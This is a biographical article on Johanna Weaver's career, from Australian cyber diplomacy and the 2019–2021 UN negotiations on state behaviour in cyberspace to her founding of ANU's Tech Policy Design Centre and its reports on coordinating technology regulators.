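# Johanna Weaver: from Australian cyber negotiator to founder of a technology policy institute

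## From commercial law to cyber diplomacy

Johanna Weaver is an Australian lawyer and former diplomat who works on technology policy. Until June 2021 she represented Australia at the United Nations (UN) in negotiations over how states should behave towards one another in cyberspace. She then founded a policy centre at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra and, after the university cut the centre's funding, co-founded an independent institute to continue the work.

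Her posts, in order (dates before September 2019 are approximate):

- Years not public: commercial litigator, then diplomat, with at least one overseas posting.
- Roughly 2017 to 2019: director of cyber policy and head of the Cyber Affairs Branch at Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT).
- By September 2019, until June 2021: special adviser to Australia's Ambassador for Cyber Affairs, and Australia's representative in two UN groups on cyber issues.
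- 2021 to 2024: founding director of the Tech Policy Design Centre (TPDC) at ANU.
- From January 2025: co-founder and executive director of the Tech Policy Design Institute (TPDi), a non-profit think tank.

The university centre probably began in 2021, though accounts differ. ANU Reporter's *ANU invests in national tech policy capability* dates the centre's pilot to September 2022. But auDA, which administers Australia's .au internet addresses, interviewed Weaver as the centre's director in late 2021, and UNIDIR (2021), the UN's disarmament research institute, gave her the same affiliation in a conference programme by that December.

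### Law, a first posting and a book

Weaver has a bachelor of laws, a bachelor of political and international studies, and a master of laws specialising in strategic cyber policy, according to a profile by FST, a technology events company. Public sources do not give the universities, the years, or where she worked as a commercial litigator, a lawyer who fights business disputes in court. In a late 2023 podcast interview, the United States Studies Centre's *Professor Johanna Weaver on AI, international humanitarian law and cyber security*, she described herself as a "reformed" litigator who had bought back her soul by joining the public service and becoming a diplomat.

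Neither the place nor the dates of her first posting are public. She told auDA that she picked up *Code 2.0*, by the American law professor Lawrence Lessig, towards the end of the posting. The book came out at the end of 2006, so the posting must have ended after that, and early enough for her to leave the diplomatic service, retrain and return to DFAT before 2019.

Lessig argues that the design of hardware and software governs people's behaviour alongside law, social custom and markets. Designers who require a website's users to give their real names, or engineers who build a network that keeps no record of who visited what, settle a question about anonymity before any parliament votes on it. Because people wrote the code, they can also change it. Weaver quoted this line to auDA: "technology is plastic. It can be remade to do things differently."

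She said this appealed to her because it showed that questions about technology are not only technical, and because she found it liberating to think that the public need not accept whatever technologists offer. The book left her asking what people should do differently if they could make technology differently. That question would understandably attract someone with her legal training, because if designing a network is a kind of rule-making, a lawyer can contribute to it without being able to program.

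Weaver is the only source for the story of the book's influence, and she told it while introducing a new centre based on the idea that good policy can redirect technology. She had publicly expressed that idea before the centre existed. In GovInsider's *Johanna Weaver, Special Adviser to Australia’s Ambassador for Cyber Affairs, Australia* (2020), when she was still a government negotiator, she complained that people too often forget that "humans shape technology".

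At some point after the posting, she left the diplomatic service and returned to study. In the podcast interview, she described the subject as what she "then called" strategic cyber policy. She was probably referring to her master's degree, which had a matching specialism. Her wording also suggests that the field had no settled name when she entered it.

### The ambassador's office

Weaver says she returned to DFAT for a job she could not refuse, establishing Australia's cyber diplomacy practice. Cyber diplomacy applies the usual work of diplomats (negotiating, lobbying, running aid programmes) to what states do to each other online and to how the internet is run.

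The department was then building an office around a new post, the Ambassador for Cyber Affairs. The government had announced the post in its cyber security strategy of April 2016, and iTnews' *Meet Australia's first 'cyber ambassador'* reported that it would go to Tobias Feakin, an academic and policy adviser on information security. According to the Lowy Institute's *Tobias Feakin*, he sat on the panel of experts that supported the review behind the strategy, and before that he had set up the cyber policy centre at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. He took office in January 2017. His job was to lead the whole government's dealings with other countries on cyber matters. According to FST's profile of Weaver, the brief covered digital trade, cyber security, cybercrime, international security, internet governance, human rights and democracy online, and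 technology for development.

At DFAT, Weaver was director of cyber policy and senior policy adviser to Feakin at the same time. According to Policy Forum's *Johanna Weaver*, she also led the Cyber Affairs Branch and worked closely with him. She most likely became director in 2017 or later, because the United Nations' *List of members of the Group of Governmental Experts* for the 2016 and 2017 negotiations lists Henry Fox as DFAT's director of cyber policy.

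The office's main policy document was the International Cyber Engagement Strategy of 2017, which set out to be "global in perspective and regional in focus". In it, Australia promised to publish periodically its view of how existing international law applies to states' conduct in cyberspace, a commitment that bore directly on the UN work Weaver would later lead. Governments often keep such views vague because a published view can be held against them. The first statement came as an annex to the strategy, and the second followed in 2019. Both appear in the Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Australian Paper* (2019) and are fairly detailed. Australia holds, for example, that a state which knows of an internationally wrongful act coming from or through its territory, and can end it, should take reasonable steps to do so.

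The regional half of the strategy had money behind it. The Cyber Cooperation Program, worth A$34 million, paid for training and advice in South-East Asia and the Pacific. Feakin listed its five areas in EU Cyber Direct's *Navigating Cyber Diplomacy in the Asia Pacific*, a joint interview with Weaver:

- understanding of the international rules for states in cyberspace;
- preventing and prosecuting cybercrime;
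- responding to cyber incidents;
- good practice in using technology for development;
- human rights and democracy online.

He said that fitting each programme to the recipient country's needs was one of the hardest parts. He also wanted donor governments to coordinate the content and timing of their workshops. His staff tried to attend the workshops because he thought they learned from the other participants. The office also developed a curriculum to teach cyber issues to non-specialist diplomats, expecting that cyber diplomacy would in time "simply become diplomacy".

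It is hard to establish how much of this was Weaver's doing. ITU's *Women in Cyber* (2021), the announcement of a talk she gave for the UN's telecommunications agency, credits her with leading a five-fold expansion of the cyber diplomacy team and establishing the capacity-building programme, but it is a speaker's introduction and gives no staff numbers. Her own phrase about "establishing" Australia's cyber diplomacy needs some qualification, since Australia had chaired a UN expert group on the subject in 2012 and 2013, and Fox had sat on another before her. It is fairer to say that she helped turn a small existing function into a dedicated office with its own budget, under an ambassador who was publicly responsible for it.

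### The UN framework and the groups that negotiated it

Information security has been on the UN's agenda since 1998, when Russia introduced a draft resolution on it. The UN has usually dealt with it through a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which experts from a limited number of states meet in private and try to agree on a report. Any one expert can block the report. *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2019), a fact sheet from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists the results of the first five groups. The first, with 15 members, met in 2004 and 2005 and failed to agree. The next three produced reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015. The fifth, with 25 members, ended in 2017 without one.

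Diplomats call the content of the three successful reports the "framework for responsible state behaviour", or the "UN framework". It has four parts.

The first part, international law, is binding. The reports affirm that existing law, in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do in cyberspace. The second part consists of 11 norms, set out in the 2015 report, which states follow voluntarily. Digital Watch's *OEWG 2019-2021 final substantive report* explains that these norms do not change states' legal rights and duties but add more specific guidance on responsible conduct. The third part consists of confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information on national laws and security strategies, which lower the risk that one government misreads what another is doing. The fourth part is capacity building, which helps countries that lack the people, skills or equipment to carry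 out the other three. Australia's regional programme provided this kind of help, and Weaver offered it to other delegations as capacity building.

Norm (f) in the UN documents shows how the parts fit together. Under it, states should not knowingly use information technology to damage or otherwise impair critical infrastructure. If a government's hackers shut down a foreign hospital's computers, the norm applies directly, provided that hospitals count as critical infrastructure. Whether the attack also breaks the law depends on the circumstances. In the EU Cyber Direct interview, Weaver listed the rules that might apply to an attack on health services: the duty not to intervene in another state's internal affairs, the ban on the use of force and, during armed conflict, international humanitarian law, which limits how the parties may fight and protects civilians. Under a companion norm, (g),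 states should protect their own critical infrastructure, and a poor country may need outside help to do that.

In December 2018 the UN General Assembly set up two new parallel groups, both with a mandate to discuss norms and international law. A resolution sponsored by the United States created a sixth GGE, made up of 25 states. Another, sponsored by Russia, created an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which every UN member state could join. In the agenda for a public consultation, DFAT (2020) described the GGE as a "closed meeting, 25 countries" and the OEWG as an "open meeting, 193 countries". The United Nations' *Report of the Open-ended Working Group* records that the OEWG, too, acted by consensus.

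The duplication resulted from the fifth GGE's failure in 2017. Bart Hogeveen, an analyst at ASPI, described the background in Open Forum's *An agenda for Australia’s lead cyber negotiator*, written as the new groups were about to begin. The fifth GGE had found no common ground on how international humanitarian law and the Charter's rules on force apply in detail to cyber operations, and had split over countermeasures, the steps a wronged state may take to make an offender stop. Relations outside the negotiations were also getting worse. Russia had interfered in the 2016 American election. Australia and its allies had publicly blamed Russia for the NotPetya virus and North Korea for the WannaCry malware, and Australia and the United States had shut the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G networks.

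Each side preferred a different forum. Supporters of the OEWG presented it as more democratic and transparent than a group of 25 members. Hogeveen thought that its mandate also invited states to reconsider what the earlier reports had settled, and that it favoured a permanent dialogue among governments under the UN. The United States, the EU's members and Australia wanted to build on the existing agreements and keep companies and civil society involved. Hogeveen wrote that the OEWG "starts from scratch", a reading that Australia set out to counter. Australia's paper of September 2019 pointed out that both resolutions had welcomed the earlier reports. Weaver (2019), in *National Statement to the Open Ended Working Group*, told delegates on the group's first day of statements that "we are not starting from scratch".

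### What her titles meant

Weaver sat in both groups while working for DFAT, so sources give her a confusing number of titles, often several in one sentence. Only one, special adviser to the Ambassador for Cyber Affairs, was her job in the department. She held it by 9 September 2019, the date of that statement. Feakin was the ambassador, a post Weaver never held.

"Head of delegation" refers to the OEWG, where she spoke for Australia. She is the first of 11 Australians named in the United Nations' *List of Participants* (2021) for the March 2021 session.

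"Representative to the GGE" and "independent expert" refer to the same seat, but the second term can mislead. "Independent" reflects the members' formal status. The UN appointed experts rather than delegations, and UNODA's *Group of Governmental Experts* describes them as experts from 25 states "working in their personal capacity". In practice, governments competed for places and filled them with their own people, so Weaver was not an outside scholar free to disagree with Canberra. Australia campaigned for its seat, Fox had been a serving DFAT official when he held the equivalent one, and Weaver was the ambassador's adviser throughout her term. ASPI's *UN Cyber Negotiations*, a notice for a webinar with her, says Australia had "government representatives" in both groups.

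"Lead negotiator" and "chief negotiator" both describe the whole assignment. Weaver told GovInsider in 2020 that she was Australia's lead negotiator in two UN processes, and Hogeveen had used the same term for the role a year earlier. He expected the job to be awkward. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and it had been assertive in blaming other governments for attacks. Yet it would also be the *de facto* voice of neighbours with other concerns. South-East Asian governments wanted their sovereign rights online respected, and Pacific states mostly needed protection from crime and espionage while they were still getting connected.

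## Negotiating rules for states in cyberspace, 2019 to 2021

In both UN groups, Weaver had to help produce a text that governments with opposed interests would all accept, because any one of them could block it. Her colleagues in the GGE included Andrey Krutskikh, the Russian president's special representative on information security, Wang Lei of China's foreign ministry and Michele Markoff of the US State Department, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021). Weaver later told auDA that the rivalries between those three countries "play out in surprising ways" at the UN. The consensus rule gave Australia, a mid-sized country, the same veto as a great power. But the veto was of little use to Australia because it wanted an agreement, so it had to offer drafts that others could accept.

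The pandemic made the negotiations harder. The GGE met in New York in December 2019 and in Geneva in February 2020, then held no formal session until April 2021, when it met online. The OEWG held its last week of talks in March 2021, partly in person and partly by video. In its closing statement, Belarus complained that the negotiators had missed the "chemistry" of meeting face to face (United Nations, *Compendium of statements in explanation of position on the final report*, 2021).

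### A plan for two groups

Weaver set out Australia's plan on 9 September 2019. She reminded delegates of the earlier GGE reports and argued that these were less demanding than they might look. Most countries, for example, already recognised that they had to protect their critical infrastructure from online threats, even if they had never connected this with a UN document. Weaver said governments still lacked guidance on "how" to apply the rest.

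She proposed to divide that work between the two groups. The OEWG, which was open to every state, would ask each government what it had done to apply the 2015 report, where it fell short and what help it needed, then consider how to provide that help. The GGE would write practical guidance on the norms and confidence-building measures, and study further how international law applies. In its national paper, the Australian Mission to the United Nations described the aim as "practical action, not protracted negotiation". Together the two groups' reports would give countries of any size a "tool kit".

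The plan was also tactically sound. A government that reports on how it applies the 2015 norms has in effect accepted them. Russia's open group would work mainly on needs and training, while the smaller, American-sponsored group would handle the disputed legal questions. Weaver did not describe the plan this way, and many poorer countries did want the help. But states that hoped to write new norms had reason to suspect that Australia was trying to end the discussion. In March 2021, Belarus was still asking for more room for states' own proposals, beyond the rules already agreed.

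### Admitting to offensive capabilities

In the same statement, Weaver told delegates that Australia develops and uses offensive cyber capabilities, the means to disrupt or damage someone else's computer systems. Few governments had publicly admitted doing the same. She said countries have a legitimate right to develop such capabilities, and it would be hypocritical of Australia to claim otherwise.

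Weaver argued for disclosure because many states already had these tools and more were building them, and it is hard to discuss the rules for using them while governments keep them secret. A government that admits to having them can publicly promise to use them lawfully, and other governments can hold it to that promise. Weaver made this promise for Australia and invited other states to do the same.

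Such an announcement may, however, make the operations look normal. Weaver anticipated this and denied that Australia wanted to encourage the "militarisation of cyberspace". She had a point, since silence had not prevented a build-up. The experts of 2015 had already recorded that a number of states were developing military capabilities. Her claim that transparency "breeds accountability" is weaker, because her statement gave other governments no operation to examine. The national paper added that trained legal officers advise the people who choose Australia's targets, but other governments still had to take Australia's word that it had kept to the law. She also went beyond disclosure by calling the development of these tools a right, which a government undecided about developing them could take as encouragement. Disclosure is probably still better than secrecy, because diplomats can quote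 a public promise back at the government that made it.

### A worked case: the hospital

During the pandemic, Weaver used attacks on health services to explain how the rules fit together. Suppose a government's hackers shut down a foreign hospital and patients die.

Norms (f) and (g) leave a gap because each state decides which infrastructure it counts as critical, so an attacker might argue that hospitals had not been designated. Weaver told EU Cyber Direct that delegations strongly supported a proposal for the OEWG to confirm that health infrastructure is critical under both norms. States did roughly that in the United Nations' *Final Substantive Report* (2021), where they stressed the importance of protecting medical facilities through the norms on critical infrastructure, and the GGE's experts wrote something similar.

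Norm (f) also has a qualification that Weaver's short summary left out. It covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law". So the legal question comes back almost at once, and Australia's national paper gives tests for the three duties she named:

- **Non-intervention.** The operation must be coercive, in the sense that it deprives the other state of control over something it is entitled to decide for itself. Disabling a hospital to force a government to change its policy would qualify. Disabling it by accident probably would not.
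- **The ban on force.** The question is whether the scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. Deaths that the attackers could reasonably have expected would count heavily.
- **Humanitarian law.** This applies only if there is an armed conflict. Attackers must then distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect.

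A government is not responsible for even a clear breach until someone can attribute the operation to it. The GGE warned that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough for this. As a first step, it suggested that the victim notify the country the attack is coming from. That country should acknowledge the notice, though doing so is not an admission, and take reasonable steps to stop the activity.

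In a December 2019 GovInsider interview, *Who decides on responsible state behaviour online?*, Weaver discussed how governments may respond to malicious activity by other states. She said that a response must not be "retaliatory", and named expelling diplomats, sanctions and law enforcement measures as options, alone or in combination. She also said the responding government should explain that it is acting because of a violation and within the rules it wants to uphold.

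These are the cautious options. A government may expel diplomats whether or not anyone has broken the law. Australia's published legal position also allows stronger responses, including countermeasures, which are acts that would be unlawful if the other side had not acted unlawfully first. Countermeasures must be proportionate and must not amount to force. The position also allows self-defence if the damage is equivalent to that of an armed attack. Weaver mentioned neither countermeasures nor self-defence in the interview.

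### What Australia proposed

The request for information in Weaver's opening statement grew into a formal proposal led by Australia and Mexico. They wanted the OEWG to recommend a national survey where governments would record how they apply the UN framework and what prevents them from doing more. Donors could then aim their training at the gaps. In March 2021 states agreed to a model survey that governments may use "on a voluntary basis", and the GGE encouraged them to use it. Weaver promised that Australia and the other sponsors would soon put it online. The survey was acceptable because it was voluntary, but this also limits its value, since a government that ignores the norms can also ignore the survey or overstate how well it follows them.

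The guidance on the 11 norms went further. Australia submitted an account of its own practice, a commentary written to suit any country, and a collection of advice from companies and civil society. The GGE devoted about ten pages of its report to such guidance. The experts suggested, for example, that governments agree on common templates for requesting help during an attack, so that requests reach the right office with the necessary details. They also stated that no state has to monitor all activity on networks in its territory. A small country with few technical staff can use advice like this more easily than the one-sentence norms of 2015.

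Australia also supported a proposal, led by Egypt and France, for a permanent UN forum called the Programme of Action. Belgium said in March 2021 that it and 50 other countries backed the idea. Australia contributed a research paper on what such a forum could learn from the UN's programme on small arms. Weaver thought that a permanent body could continue discussing law and norms while paying more attention to surveys and tailored training. But the General Assembly had already created a second OEWG, to run from 2021 to 2025, so both 2021 reports recommended only that states "further" elaborate the Programme of Action, including in that group. Weaver put on record that Australia saw the new OEWG as one possible place for this work among others.

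Her fourth concern was the shortage of women among the negotiators. In her opening statement she noted that only three of the roughly 35 delegates who spoke before her were women. She helped initiate the Women in International Security and Cyberspace Fellowship, which the governments of Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain ran jointly to bring women into the talks. According to EU Cyber Direct, the fellowship led to women and men making an equal share of interventions for the first time in discussions under the UN's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. In its closing statement, Argentina praised the fellowship as a valuable contribution from several regions. Of the four proposals, this one had the most visible result during the talks, though Weaver said that having more women in the room is not enough if they cannot contribute meaningfully.

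### The dispute over humanitarian law

Weaver told auDA that she was "especially proud" of Australia's role in helping to secure recognition that international humanitarian law applies to the use of information technology in armed conflict. Specialists had little doubt that it did, since the law applies whatever weapons the parties use. The 2015 report had listed four of the law's principles (humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction) but had not named the law itself.

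When the next group tried to mention humanitarian law by name, Russia, China, Cuba and several other countries objected, according to Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace* (2021). Cuba explained that the reference would "legitimize a scenario of war and military actions". The worry is understandable, because humanitarian law permits attacks on military targets as well as forbidding attacks on civilians, and a country with few cyber weapons might prefer the UN to say that cyberspace should stay free of war. But the rules on how to fight apply whether or not anyone approves of the fighting. If they did not apply online, civilians would lose their protection when states went to war there anyway.

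In the OEWG, the objectors kept any mention of humanitarian law out of the report that states adopted on 12 March 2021. Its section on international law reaffirms that the UN Charter applies and that states must seek to settle disputes peacefully. In her closing statement, Weaver regretted that a "small number of delegations", which she did not name, had resisted a reference to humanitarian law. As she understood it, they did not dispute the law itself but feared that mentioning it would encourage militarisation. She responded by citing the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that recognising the law neither encourages militarisation nor legitimises conflict. Austria would also have liked a clearer statement.

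The group's chair, the Swiss ambassador Jürg Lauber, moved this and other disputed material into a separate summary that did not need consensus. The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace noted in *The OEWG Final Report: Some Progress, Much Remains Unresolved* (2021) that states could agree only because they had divided the draft this way.

Weaver called the result "balanced on a knife's point" and urged everyone to support it. In her statement, Australia accepted with regret that the final text put the voluntary norms before the binding law, a change that China had requested. It stressed that states had not agreed on any need for new binding obligations, since it thought that governments should first obey the rules they had. Weaver also asked for a comma to replace a stray full stop in the paragraph on health care. The full stop separated the norms on critical infrastructure from the words identifying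 them as those the General Assembly had already endorsed, and a later negotiator could have exploited the gap.

Eleven weeks later, on 28 May, the GGE completed its own report, which did name international humanitarian law. The experts noted that this law "applies only in situations of armed conflict" and recalled the four principles "where applicable". They called for more study of "how and when" the principles apply, and added that recalling them in no way legitimises or encourages conflict.

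The wording gave each side something it needed. The objectors could read "only" as keeping the laws of war out of peacetime. The other side got confirmation that those laws do apply in armed conflict, which Just Security's analysis treats as the report's one major substantive advance. The last part, on not legitimising conflict, answers Cuba's objection almost directly.

The experts also did not settle whether sovereignty is a binding rule that a cyber operation can break or, as Britain held, only a general principle. They treated a state's duty to stop attacks from its territory as a voluntary norm, although several governments consider it legally binding. They did not mention countermeasures by name, and referred to self-defence only as an "inherent right" to take measures that the Charter recognises. Even on humanitarian law, they did not say whether an exchange of purely digital attacks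 can amount to an armed conflict, or whether deleting civilian data counts as attacking a civilian object.

The public record does not show who drafted the sentence on humanitarian law, so it is hard to say how much of it is Weaver's doing. Australia had argued since 2017 that the law applies, so her claim that the delegation helped is credible. But 25 experts had to accept the wording, and the most important consent came from countries that had refused it four years earlier. The American expert gave particular thanks to Vladimir Shin of Russia and Wang Lei of China for helping the group to "rise above our differences". The OEWG's long discussion probably also helped, since the same arguments appear in Lauber's summary.

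### Afterwards

Weaver left the negotiations in June 2021 and later founded a university centre, partly because of what she had seen during the talks. In December the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by both reports. Two months later, Russia, whose expert had joined the consensus, launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

She took up the subject in a keynote speech in June 2022 at CyCon, NATO's annual conference on cyber conflict in Tallinn. According to the summary published by her podcast, Tech Mirror (2022), she discussed her part in the talks on humanitarian law and what it meant after the invasion. She also told her hosts some "hard truths" about the rules-based international order, and said that its supporters needed to make a more persuasive case for it, especially where NATO's own cyber operations were concerned. She said the order was "ours to lose" and would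 not come back if lost. The speech continued her 2019 argument that governments with offensive capabilities should be open about them and commit to the rules, but it put the burden more plainly on the Western side.

Weaver's 2023 article in The Conversation, *Governments and hackers agree the laws of war must apply in cyberspace*, slightly overstates the 2021 agreement when it says that every UN member explicitly recognised that the laws of war apply to cyber operations. Only a group of 25 states did so explicitly. The report that all members negotiated omits the wording, which the other states accepted indirectly through the General Assembly's resolution. Weaver also conceded that agreeing on rules "doesn't prevent irresponsible actors from breaking them", and pointed to the International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor had signalled that his office would collect evidence of cyber warfare.

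The permanent forum took until July 2025, when the second OEWG agreed to create it. UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) calls it the Global Mechanism for short. Its full title includes "advancing responsible State behaviour", a phrase from the title of Weaver's GGE. Australia had argued early for a permanent body, but other countries had led the proposal and Weaver had been out of government for four years, so she can claim only a small share of the credit.

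The new body also works by consensus, so a state that dislikes a proposal can still keep it out of the agreed text, a weakness that ICT4Peace pointed out in 2021. Progress on the norms has been slow. In the second OEWG's final report, United Nations (2025), states reaffirmed the reports of 2021 and recalled, in almost the same words as four years earlier, that there are 11 voluntary norms and that "additional norms could be developed".

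## Building a university policy centre and losing it, 2021 to 2024

During the UN negotiations, Weaver dealt with senior people from governments and companies around the world and concluded that technology was changing faster than the rules for it in every country. She told auDA that this lag was harming society, and that closing it would mean "disrupting" how governments design tech policy, meaning the laws, rules and public decisions that shape how people make and use technology. ANU appointed her to direct a new centre, the TPDC, to attempt this.

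### Slow laws and hurried laws

In the launch announcement, which InnovationAus reported in *Former diplomat to head ANU tech policy centre*, Weaver's first examples were two domestic stories from the previous week's news: the use of COVID check-in data to investigate alleged crimes, and the use of technology to abuse women. She also complained that Australians talked mostly about "which states may be hacking us", a serious problem but one of many. She had just spent years working on that problem, so this was a marked change of subject. The centre had four broad themes: people, power, democracy and data.

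Weaver criticised slow lawmaking, but she also told auDA that many governments were adopting "knee-jerk" policies. She said she did not blame people for associating regulation with red tape. Her remedy was for government, industry, civil society and academics to design policy together from an early stage.

The case for this is mainly about information. Riley reported in *Tech Policy Design Kit gets a workshop test run* that Weaver thought public servants often misunderstood how a technology worked but had trouble finding out. Companies often joined so late that they were only "tweaking around the edges". The risk is that companies, which can pay people to attend every consultation, end up with the most say.

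Weaver also claimed that well-designed policy would "reward innovation" as well as prevent harm. In her later research she argued that clear rules give companies the certainty they need to invest, and that rules consistent with those of similar countries make Australia a better place to do business. She thought some areas might need less regulation. Her claim about innovation is plausible, but she assumed it without testing it.

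The lag itself is easy to overstate. In a 2013 article, the law professor Bennett Moses argues that general rules on contracts, property and competition are often enough for a new technology, and that much technical change causes no regulatory crisis. She included the article in *Answers to Questions on Notice* (Bennett Moses, 2024), a bundle of papers for a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry into AI.

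### When the centre began

Most of the evidence supports a 2021 start. Riley, writing in mid-2022, put the start in September 2021, and the centre's podcast began that December. Startup Daily's *Atlassian and government back tech policy think tank after ANU cans it* (2025) gives 2021 as the founding year. ANU Reporter dated the pilot to September 2022, and How repeated that date in *Tech Policy Design Centre proves its worth to ANU*.

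ANU's date of September 2022 also conflicts with its own list of what the pilot achieved, which includes two earlier items, the podcast and a research report that the centre published in May 2022. ANU probably got the year wrong by one, since it and Riley agree on the month. The university might have begun a separate round of pilot funding in 2022, but none of these accounts mentions one. September 2021 is therefore the best date for the opening. The announcement came earlier, and iTnews' *ANU to set up a tech policy design centre* reported then that the university had not yet set an opening date.

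### A podcast, an atlas and a kit

Weaver launched the podcast, *Tech Mirror*, with two episodes on 20 December 2021. In the first, she interviewed Paul Fletcher, then the communications minister, about online trolling, encryption and the code under which digital platforms bargain with news publishers. In the second, a business economist, a journalist and a social media researcher discussed the interview and the weaknesses of the government's recent changes. Later guests included the chair of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia and a spokesperson for the Belarusian hackers known as the Cyber Partisans. ANU called it Australia's leading tech policy podcast, but the audience was small. At one point its hosting page showed 41 episodes and 12,300 downloads, an average of about 300 per episode.

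The Tech Policy Atlas, released in 2022, is a public library of national technology laws, strategies and regulations. Users can sort them by country, jurisdiction, category and type. Anyone could propose an entry, and the centre's staff checked the submissions, according to Technology Decisions' *ANU researchers publish Tech Policy Atlas*. The trade publication ARN reported that the atlas opened with 36 countries and more than 2,000 entries, linked to primary documents and archived copies. ANU's *World-leading atlas puts global tech policy on the map* (2023) reported 72 jurisdictions and more than 5,000 records by November 2023. A government drafting a privacy law could use the atlas to see how others had written theirs, but not to learn whether those laws had worked. The atlas needed staff to keep it current, so it was vulnerable if the centre lost its funding.

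The Tech Policy Design Kit was the most direct attempt to apply Weaver's remedy. Giggacher, a writer for ANU, reported that the centre developed it with the Tech Council of Australia, an industry lobby group, and the Digital Technology Taskforce in the prime minister's department. A trial version appeared in mid-2022 with three modules: principles for tech policy, a guide to how government makes policy, and plain explanations of subjects such as AI, quantum computing and semiconductors. The centre was also working on a "who's who" of government departments and a guide to how Australian technology companies raise money.

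Weaver wanted the kit to save both sides from explaining the same basics at every meeting. She was thinking particularly of small local companies, which have no government relations staff to tell them whom to approach. The centre's partners came from government and industry, while civil society took part only through consultation, a weaker role than her proposed remedy had given it.

ANU Reporter also lists the launch of the Parliamentary Friends of Tech Policy among the centre's achievements. Parliamentary friendship groups bring together members of parliament who share an interest, but they are informal and have no formal power over legislation. ANU named no members or meetings, so it is hard to judge what the group achieved.

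### Who should regulate technology?

The centre's main research was a two-part project by Weaver and Sarah O'Connor, a researcher there. They published the first part, *Tending the Tech-Ecosystem*, in May 2022, during a federal election campaign. They asked whether Australia needed a single new regulator for technology, better-equipped existing regulators, or a mixture of the two.

In March 2022 the centre interviewed 32 heads and senior representatives of regulators, government departments, companies and civil society groups. Each interview lasted about an hour, and the centre promised not to attribute answers by name. Weaver and O'Connor grouped the answers by theme. They defined their words for quantity in advance, using "most", for example, to mean everyone except one or two people. They also commissioned summaries of how 14 jurisdictions, including China, Estonia, Fiji and the European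 Union, organise their tech regulators.

None of the 32 interviewees wanted a single "super tech regulator", and none of the 14 jurisdictions had one. They preferred to give existing regulators more skills and money, with more transparency and accountability in return. All thought a regulator must understand how technology companies make money and be able to call on independent technical experts. They disagreed about how much expertise it needs on its own staff. A minority thought regulators needed hands-on experience in the industry, an idea the head of one regulator called "nonsense" and "rot".

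The unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, because few of the 27 organisations in the sample had much reason to want a super regulator. They included the competition, privacy, communications and online safety regulators, whose work it might have absorbed, and companies such as Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, which it would have supervised. The interviewees were divided on the narrower question of whether new powers should go to new specialist regulators or to existing ones. The international comparison shows that those places had not tried a super regulator, which is some reason for caution but not evidence that one would fail.

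Microsoft sponsored the report, and its staff gave more than one of the interviews. Its director of corporate affairs, Belinda Dennett, was one of the named peer reviewers, a poor choice because she worked for the sponsor. She also praised the report in ANU Reporter's *Major report calls for new tech regulation model*. The centre disclosed the sponsorship and said it kept full control of its findings. Some evidence supports this. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had recently spoken with interest about a dedicated digital regulatory commission, and Weaver and O'Connor quoted him but proposed something else.

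Their own proposal was for seven bodies to coordinate the existing ones: a cabinet committee led by the prime minister, a council of the heads of departments and regulators, separate boards for policymakers and regulators, a forum of 25 outside representatives, a panel of experts and a secretariat. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin called the proposal "remarkably concrete" and also complicated.

Two speakers at the launch had a more basic objection, according to How, in *Regulation*. Kate Pounder, who ran the Tech Council, said there was no such thing as a tech regulator, because every regulator now has to deal with technology. Rod Sims, a former head of the competition regulator, warned that an industry that insists it is different may be "inviting even more specific regulation". Weaver replied that technology was no more unusual than construction or finance, but that regulators had had decades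 to learn how those sectors worked. Her answer explains why regulators need to learn about technology, but not quite why it needs its own cabinet committee. Both critics later joined her advisory board.

### Coordination without a tsar

The second report, *Cultivating Coordination*, came out in February 2023, with support from ANU and Microsoft. For it, Weaver and O'Connor tested the seven-body model in consultations in Australia and abroad and compared it with similar bodies in other countries. Weaver had said in 2021 that lagging rules needed fixing "urgently", but she now warned against letting the urge to act quickly get in the way of good design, and put more of the blame on departments working separately.

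*Cultivating Coordination* gives several examples. A 2018 law intended to help security agencies deal with encryption had, in the authors' view, hurt Australian businesses and undermined human rights because its designers focused on a single problem. The government had also proposed an online privacy code and new privacy penalties while a long review of the whole Privacy Act was still under way. Digital identity schemes depend on both privacy and cyber security, yet different ministers and committees handled the three areas.

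The revised model was simpler:

- Ministers would meet monthly, with the prime minister in the chair, before tech proposals went to cabinet.
- Department heads and regulators would meet quarterly as a Tech Policy Council. It would stay out of enforcement decisions, to protect the regulators' independence.
- The existing Digital Platform Regulators Forum, made up of the four regulators for competition, privacy, communications and online safety, would take in two financial regulators and cover technology more broadly.
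- A coordination office, preferably in the prime minister's department, would support the others and give outsiders one place to go.

The office would also keep a public register of tech policy proposals. An official who entered a proposal would get a warning if another department was consulting on something similar or at the same time. Outsiders could subscribe to updates and find out whom to contact. This is probably the most useful idea in the report, because it deals with a specific failure and would need little political effort. The office would also run public forums and pay daily allowances to some participants from civil society and universities, but not from technology companies. That would partly offset the companies' advantage in open consultations.

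In *Catalysing a new era of an Australian tech policy*, an opinion article published with the report, Weaver argued against appointing a "tech czar". She thought putting one person in charge would create new silos, "tech" and "the rest". She also stressed that the model would be largely cost-neutral. The only new money would pay for a deputy secretary to run the office, while departments would lend most of the other staff and share the running costs. The departments would still have to do without the staff they lent.

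The model's larger weakness is that it changed nobody's powers. A minister who disliked the council's advice could ignore it, and the monthly meetings would work only if a prime minister kept making time for them. Weaver and O'Connor wrote that coordination was no cure-all, and called the model a "stepping stone" to a time when tech policy would be an ordinary part of public policy. In this they partly agreed with Pounder and Sims.

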